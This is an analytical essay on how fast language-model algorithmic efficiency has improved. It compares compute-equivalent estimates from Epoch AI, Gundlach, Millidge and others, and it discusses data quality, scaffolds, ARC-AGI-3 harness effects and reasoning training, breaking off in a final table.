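Developers of the leading models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it, and the estimates can be far off. Mertens and colleagues, for example, estimate that the compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens), which implies about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, and is probably much too high. A single error like this has little effect on a fit to 809 models, but it can badly distort a comparison between a few leading ones.

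The small number of usable models also gives researchers' choices a lot of influence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports several alternatives to its main estimate:

- Estimating k from all models instead of three families gives 2.7x a year for the most capable models.
- Following the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, gives about 9x.
- Following the cheapest model at each level gives a median of 10x, with results from 2x to 400x.
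- Fitting capability to compute and date in one step gives 20x.

All four methods are defensible and use largely the same data. A 95% interval from any one covers only the uncertainty within that method, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Trends are also hard to measure because models soon score close to the maximum on a test. One that distinguished models well in 2023 may be useless by 2025. Combining many tests helps, but developers may also tune their models for the best-known ones. *Rosetta Stone* checked for this and found that models looked slightly more capable on tests that major developers report than on other tests. The difference equalled about a fifth of a year's progress and wasn't statistically significant, so tuning for tests probably doesn't explain most of the measured gains.

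Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out in 2024, while the newer studies use scores that include its benefits but mostly lack figures for its compute. Scher thought the missing compute was below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of his models, in which case it hardly matters, but it matters more for models such as Grok 4, whose post-training used a lot of compute. The only separate yearly rate for post-training that Ho found was an informal estimate of 3x from Anthropic, given without any reasoning. Multiplying that by 3x for pretraining gives 9x, which is close to Ho's guess but is weak evidence for it.

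### Do better laboratories use more compute?

The most serious statistical objection is to the assumption that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) pointed out that developers differ in skill, and that a developer's skill may affect how much compute it uses.

If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, their models are better for both reasons. The formula accounts only for the compute, so it overestimates the effect of compute. It then attributes too much of the improvement over time to growing compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates algorithmic progress if developers with good methods use less compute because they can beat their rivals without it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5%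 when skill and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

Whitfill found a clue that the 2024 formula may overestimate how fast efficiency improves. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for training data, β, of about 0.37, whereas the formula gives about 0.04. The formula therefore seems to underestimate the benefit of more data and attribute the difference to the passage of time. Correcting for this would divide the growth rate by about nine. Compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and efficiency would grow only about 1.1x a year.

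Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work. But Whitfill described the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.1x also fits badly with direct comparisons such as the one between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids part of the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within model families, where the developer and the recipe stay the same, but it relies on only 12 models for this estimate.

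A better solution would be to train models with old and new methods at several scales and measure the difference. Such experiments are expensive at the scale of leading models, and companies that have done them have little reason to publish the results.

### A trend with an uncertain slope

Forecasters can extrapolate a steady trend even if they don't understand it. Ho and colleagues compared the rate of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. However, they had too little data to detect smaller changes, and their formula assumes smooth growth. Gundlach and colleagues concluded from their experiments that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of small refinements between rare, large advances.

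Even if efficiency improves at a steady rate, uncertainty about that rate compounds. At 3x a year, efficiency grows 81-fold in four years, and at 10x it grows 10,000-fold. Ho's interval of 2x to 50x a year gives a range of 16-fold to about 6 million-fold. For training compute, the low and high ends of the estimated growth rate lead to totals that differ by a factor of only about five after four years.

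Forecasters can avoid much of this uncertainty if they only want to know how capable the best models will be. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the most capable models have improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Forecasters can extend this trend without knowing how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods. But a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, when reasoning models spread.

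The split becomes important if compute stops growing at its usual rate. The same study estimates that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute (range 0.1 to 0.5). Progress without more compute could therefore continue at anywhere from less than a fifth of the present pace to almost the full pace.

### Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year

Aschenbrenner projects half an OOM a year, or 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a range of 1 to 3. That is close to some of these estimates and well below others.

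| Source | OOMs per year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | 1.0 | 4 |
| MIRI (catch-up) | 1.2 to 1.8 | 4.8 to 7 |

Aschenbrenner's rate agrees well with the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but he relied on Epoch AI's work, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The closest independent check is Mertens and colleagues' rate of shared progress, which is almost the same as his. The two highest rates, from Ho and Scher, don't refute his, because Ho's guess includes post-training, much of which Aschenbrenner counted as unhobbling, and Scher measured catch-up.

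The 2 OOMs therefore still look like a reasonable central guess for what he meant by algorithmic efficiency, though perhaps slightly low. His range of 1 to 3 OOMs over four years was too narrow. It works out to 1.8x to 5.6x a year, close to the interval in the first version of the 2024 study, but the wider interval in the published version would give 0.7 to 7.2 OOMs over the same period.

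## Where the efficiency gains come from

GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency had improved 10x a year in between, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that this looks strange, even though 10x a year is his own best guess. Both models are transformers, and the differences between their designs seem far too small to explain a factor of a million.

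Forecasters need to know where efficiency gains come from. Many small inventions would probably continue at a steady rate, while a few large ones would come at irregular intervals. Gains from better data depend on the supply of data. And if some methods work better at larger scales, efficiency will appear to improve as long as compute keeps growing, even if nobody invents anything new.

### Removing one component at a time

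Gundlach and colleagues looked for the small inventions with ablation experiments. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
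| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting the weights | 1.67x |
| "Rotary" instead of "sinusoidal" encoding of each token's position | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two formulas that the network's units apply to their inputs | 1.17x |
| A different schedule for the size of the weight adjustments | under 1.05x |

Each of these changes reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and their benefits overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to an early transformer, predicts that an LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach the chosen loss. It actually needed 7.9 times as much.

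Some components were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. These were 2x for mixture of experts, about 1.6x for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), and up to 3x for better datasets. Including them raises the total to about 76x. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 implies a gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

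### Why a gain can grow with scale

A new method becomes more valuable as compute grows if its loss falls more steeply than the old method's. Suppose the old method's loss, minus the unavoidable part, is aC^(−α), and the new method's is bC^(−β). The gain follows in three steps:

1. With compute C, the old method reaches an avoidable loss of aC^(−α).
2. The new method reaches the same loss with compute C′, where bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α). Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).
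3. The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′, so f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the exponent on C is 1/6, so the gain rises by a factor of 10^(1/6), or about 1.5, for each tenfold increase in compute. After five tenfold increases, the gain is 6.8 times as large, even if nothing new has been invented.

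Small errors in the exponents change the result a lot over such a large range. If β were 0.065 instead of 0.06, the same five increases would multiply the gain by about 14.

Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows about 1.9x for each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer was introduced, gives an advantage of about 77x.

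They also trained an early-style transformer with older versions of four components. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. The newer versions somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every scale, but they hardly changed how quickly loss falls with compute.

### Two changes and a long extrapolation

The second scale-dependent gain came when the Chinchilla study corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on parameters. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the older advice would mean training a model with 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens, or less than one token per parameter, when about 20 would be best. According to their formula, correcting the mistake reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about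 7 at 10²³.

The figure of 3.7 is probably too high. It uses the Chinchilla formula's original constants, and the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 2.4. It also assumes that developers followed the older advice exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they can't confirm this, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three times as many tokens as that advice implies for its compute.

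They then combined all the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Gain | OOMs | Share of OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The 3,360x figure comes from the revised version of the study. In the first version, Gundlach and colleagues reported 6,930x, with almost the same share from scale-dependent changes. The older figure still appears in the listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

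Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, or nearly two years' worth. But they warned that this estimate might be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more compute. Their formula tracks progress by publication date, and compute was growing over the same years, so a gain from larger scale could easily look like one that came with time.

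The main weakness of the new explanation is that the experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The LSTM runs went up to only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating their results over five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

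Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. With the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, inside the range of their experiments, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The LSTMs' exponent is also less certain than the transformers', because researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

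Even with the same curves, the size of the gain depends on which model gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The published constants imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an early-style transformer trained with that amount and the better allocation. If the LSTM gets the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the transformer can match it with about a 230th of the compute, a gain of about 230x. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first gives a gain about six times larger, and the 3,360x total uses it.

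The evidence that some gains grow with scale is therefore much better than the evidence about their size. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, also found that the advantage of mixture of experts over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and measured a gain of over 7x in a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this gain as a constant 2x, so they may have understated the role of scale.

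### The case for better data

The figures in the previous part all measure loss on fixed text, so they mostly miss the benefits of better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that data has been the main source of improvement and that forecasters have wrongly credited algorithms.

His best example compares Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. He wrote that their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure material from the web, such as old forum posts, but the tests don't cover it.

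Millidge also pointed to the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believed most of it came from the large AI laboratories. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and pay for detailed copies of popular websites in which models can practise. This spending shows that the laboratories value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves them.

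Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence. He suggested training an old and a new model design on both an old and a new dataset, using the same compute each time, to see whether the new design or the new data helped more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han described a small version of this experiment. They picked one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7x gain.

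Multiplying the two gains predicts a total of 44x. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and data together, efficiency grew 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The benefits of data and recipes seem to overlap, much as those of a transformer's components do. That overlap is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent. They based that conclusion on test scores from a single level of compute, where adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation.

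The choice of tests also affects which data looks good. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han say this is because much of this material does little to help a model answer everyday questions in English. The result might have been very different on a programming test.

The advantage of better data may not hold at larger scales. A small model can store only so much, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, whereas a large one can learn from mixed material. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the model has to train on the same text repeatedly and learns less each time. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) therefore argues that developers need to consider their compute budget when choosing a filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds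 that, with enough compute, unfiltered data can work best. If so, the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale, while the benefit of transformers grows.

Another large comparison, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its newest dataset had a claimed gain of 10x.

Patel and Han may also have missed some of the most important data. Most of their datasets were selections from Common Crawl. They didn't test material from paid experts or text written by AI models, which leading developers now use heavily. Ho noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

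The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues explain why loss on fixed text fell so quickly, while Millidge mostly discusses test scores. Data probably explains a large part of the improvement in test scores, but Patel and Han's figures of 12.0x and 3.7x are a poor guide to its exact share in models trained with millions of times more compute.

### Small improvements at a fixed size

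The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition, lets researchers study new methods with data and scale held fixed. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They publish the details of every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to estimate how quickly training improves.

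Gundlach found that the compute needed had fallen by about 1.6x a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30-fold in total. Most records beat the previous one by a modest amount, and changes to the network's design contributed most. Faster software contributed only about 1.1x over the whole competition, although the starting code was already highly optimised. These details are approximate because he used AI models to classify the improvements and estimate the FLOP.

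The first version of the study on LSTMs and transformers implied almost the same rate, 1.58x a year, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach himself calls the match suspicious. The 1.58x covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the study predicts a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun suggests 6.77x. Some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only for that task and model size, and the competition's founder has said that some are unlikely to help larger models.

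Steven Byrnes gives an even lower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2x for others they left out. His first guess was 3x to 5x, but he raised it after readers objected, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

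Byrnes then checked his view against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost. In his breakdown of that saving, better data is the largest factor, at 8x. Nanochat trains on carefully selected educational material, which obviously helps on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Gundlach doubts that better text explains all of Byrnes's factor of 8. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and probably with a poor balance between parameters and data. Training once on a larger dataset might have saved a lot of compute, even if the text were no better. He guesses that text quality alone accounts for 2x to 4x. Part of the factor of 8 may therefore come from using data better, and belong with the Chinchilla correction.

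In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy, who built nanochat, calculated that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen about 2.5x a year. Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading company regularly finds small improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and very occasionally large ones of about 10x. It takes about thirteen small improvements to equal one large one. He guessed that these improvements together now make the leading models about 4x more efficient each year, compared with 1.68x in a paper his team published in 2020.

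Byrnes found this hard to believe. He took Amodei to mean that efficiency had improved at least 3,000-fold in seven years, of which the core algorithms could explain only a factor of about 10. He attributed much of the rest to the double counting of hardware gains described earlier. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, but Byrnes wasn't persuaded.

Amodei's wording suggests that his 4x figure includes hardware. He wrote that new generations of chips shift the cost curve as better algorithms do, and that the 1.68x figure left hardware out. If total cost falls 4x a year, dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49x for chips leaves about 2.7x for everything else, which is close to the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues. The 2.7x is well above Byrnes's 30% a year, but it also covers better data and better use of the chips.

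On this reading, Amodei hasn't made an error. Forecasters can multiply his number by the growth in spending, but multiplying it by the growth in FLOP would count the better chips twice.

### How the trend depends on compute

If many of the gains depend on scale, the trend can last only while compute grows. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows about 1.3x a year if compute grows 5x a year. If compute stops growing, so does the gain, and only new inventions and better data can then improve efficiency.

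The studies at fixed scales give a rough idea of how fast that would be. The speedrun gives about 1.6x a year without better data, and Patel and Han's experiment gives 1.57x with better data. Over four years, 1.6x a year compounds to 6.6x, and 3x a year to 81x. The lower rate may be an underestimate, because both studies used small models and public methods and left out post-training.

Even if compute keeps growing, forecasters can go wrong by counting the switch from LSTMs to transformers twice. A scaling law fitted to current transformers already includes their advantage over LSTMs, which makes the curve steeper. A forecaster who starts from that law and adds 3x a year for algorithmic progress includes the advantage again, because much of that rate comes from the switch. Only improvements on current transformers should be added to the law.

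Large inventions are the hardest to forecast. The transformer arrived in 2017 and the Chinchilla correction in 2022, but two events are far too few to predict a third. Scale-dependent inventions may also attract little attention at first. The Chinchilla correction improved efficiency by only about 20% at 10²⁰ FLOP, so small experiments barely showed how much it would matter at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even look worse than existing ones until someone tries them at a large enough scale.

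Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that larger experiments should make such methods easier to find. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. Forethought also suggests that greater scale may make possible methods that have no past equivalent. Forecasts based on past rates could therefore be too high or too low, which also makes it harder to say how much automated researchers could achieve without more compute.

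Small refinements and data work are steadier because they don't depend on any single discovery. Companies can also plan their spending on data, much as they do on chips. But both sources have limits. Byrnes points out that software can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed, and Patel and Han warn that filtering the same web archive can yield only limited gains. After that, developers need new text from people or models, and Patel and Han's experiment didn't test how well text from models would work.

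## Unhobbling techniques and what they add

After pretraining, developers can improve a model for far less than it costs to train a larger one. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of chosen examples), give it tools, change its instructions, or let it work on a problem for longer. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues sorted these techniques into five categories and estimated compute-equivalent gains for examples of each.

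| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on school mathematics | none | up to 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that explores many possible solutions | over 10 on programming | none | about 80x |
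| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Better fine-tuning data | Programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | over 22 on programming puzzles | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. That figure leaves out human labour, which can be large. For one technique, people checked 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

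Some of the estimates come from a rough formula, which assumes that every tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds the same number of points to a score. For example, checking each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised a model's mathematics score by about 8 percentage points. When neither model used this change, a model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the first. Under the formula, the 8 points are therefore worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

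The survey probably overstates how much the typical technique helps. Researchers tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models if it is flattering. Most of the estimates are for models from 2020 to 2023, so they are better evidence about how the techniques work than about what they would add to a model today.

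### Training on human ratings

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022, in three steps:

1. People wrote about 13,000 examples of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. People compared different responses to the same instruction, and OpenAI trained a "reward model" to predict which they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This kind of training by trial and error is known as reinforcement learning.

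All this took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining. According to *Situational Awareness*, human raters liked a small InstructGPT model's responses at least as much as those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger.

Davidson and colleagues get their larger figure for instruction following, over 3,900, by multiplying a gain of over 30 from the written examples by a gain of over 130 from reinforcement learning. The measure is generous because it is based on raters' approval, which the training was designed to increase.

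### Writing out steps and trying more than once

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it has only a few passes through the network to solve it. Writing out the steps gives it more passes and lets it use earlier results in later steps.

In its original 2022 form, chain-of-thought prompting meant putting a few worked examples in the prompt. On two sets of school mathematics problems, this improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than did moving to the 540-billion-parameter version, which took about nine times as much compute to train. The gain was smaller on other mathematics tests. It was also probably overestimated, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

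Another approach is to have a model try a problem several times and choose one of its answers. The simplest way to choose is by majority vote. Another is to train a "verifier", a model that estimates whether an answer is correct. In a 2021 study, a GPT-3 model attempted 7,500 practice problems, and researchers trained a verifier on the results. For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

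This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A computer can run a program to see whether it passes a test, but no similar check exists for a short story.

### Tools and longer context

Tools make up for specific weaknesses. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, and a search engine provides facts missing from the training data. With tools, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, but it was hardly any better at translation, even with a translation tool.

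Retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant text while the model is writing, has similarly uneven results. In one study, it improved predictions of Wikipedia articles as much as using 43 times the training compute would have, but it barely helped on two other collections of text.

A longer context lets users put more of the relevant material in the prompt. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 32,000 at its release, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, over a million. When researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a dictionary and a grammar of a language almost absent from the web, it learned to use the language from those alone.

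### Scaffolds and GPT-4's results as an agent

A scaffold combines several of these techniques. The cleanest way to measure its effect is to keep the model fixed and change only the software around the model.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on 30%. METR then raised the score to 38% by adding better tools and prompts, along with a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step.

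Aschenbrenner cited these results, although his middle figure of 20% was for GPT-4 as first released. OpenAI's post-training accounted for about three quarters of the rise. METR's scaffold improvements added only 8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Post-training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

Both gains may be somewhat inflated, because METR chose some of the tasks after seeing that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could do at least a few of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have raised the 5%.

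### Recent comparisons of scaffolds

Newer comparisons differ on how much scaffolds matter. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones for programming, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured the "time horizon", which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time.

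The commercial scaffolds were no better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's tasks had to be done without help. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

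*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger differences. It tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that required web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold alternated between acting and looking at the result, another wrote a complete plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 points apart for GPT-5.5. Opus gained the most of the three Anthropic models on these questions, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

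The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, though many users would leave it on.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs each model in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same score by a factor of about 100. On one set of scientific programming tasks, a specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the source of Starace's questions, a specialised scaffold helped some models and made others worse.

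Their results depend heavily on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, and many of the other scaffolds were built for a particular test. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. Together, the studies suggest that replacing a badly suited scaffold can help a lot, but replacing one good general scaffold with another may not.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

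The most dramatic recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports the model's scores on two harnesses, or scaffolds used for testing.

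| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which shortens the history when it gets too long. At maximum effort, the run with more memory also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

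OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. In July 2026, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out each game again after every move. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

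For people who already use OpenAI's products, the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is mostly a correction to the measurement rather than a new gain from unhobbling. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products already keep that reasoning. The standard harness removes it so that models from different companies can be compared under the same conditions.

Comparing models tested on different harnesses is another source of error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement, but one of 55 points rather than 92.

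### Training models to reason

Prompts can get a model to write out its steps, but they don't make it good at choosing them. In reasoning training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains of thought more likely. The model can learn to check its work, notice a mistake and try another approach.

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training. They compared OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

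On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the gain was about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

These numbers are rough. Later models in the GPT series also benefited from better pretraining methods, so the curve probably overstates the effect of compute, which would make the gain from reasoning look too small. For Anthropic, Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

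Reasoning improved results on a fairly broad range of tests. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The gains were largest in mathematics and similar subjects, while reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. But most tests have clear answers, so they may overstate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

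Ho and Berg attributed about half the gain to the training itself and half to the longer reasoning at test time. An even split in orders of magnitude (OOMs) would be about 3x from each. The training clearly has some effect, because reasoning models still beat their base models on mathematics and science when users turn off the extra thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord stresses the gain from longer reasoning, which someone has to pay for every time the model answers a question.

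According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, only four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress about two to three times faster than that of ordinary models. But developers changed several other things in the same months, so reasoning training may not account for all of the improvement.

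### Exchanging test-time compute for training compute

If a model can do better by thinking for longer, a developer can either train a better model or use more compute on each answer. The clearest estimate of this trade-off is still Jones's 2021 result for the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of test-time compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, a program trained with 100 times less compute would need about 250 times more compute per move to play equally well.

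Nobody seems to have measured this as carefully for language models, but the published gains allow a rough comparison. The last column below is the OOMs of extra test-time compute divided by the OOMs of training compute they replaced, so lower is better.

| Technique | Extra test-time compute | Equivalent training compute | OOMs at test time per OOM of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex | varied | varied | about 1.2 |
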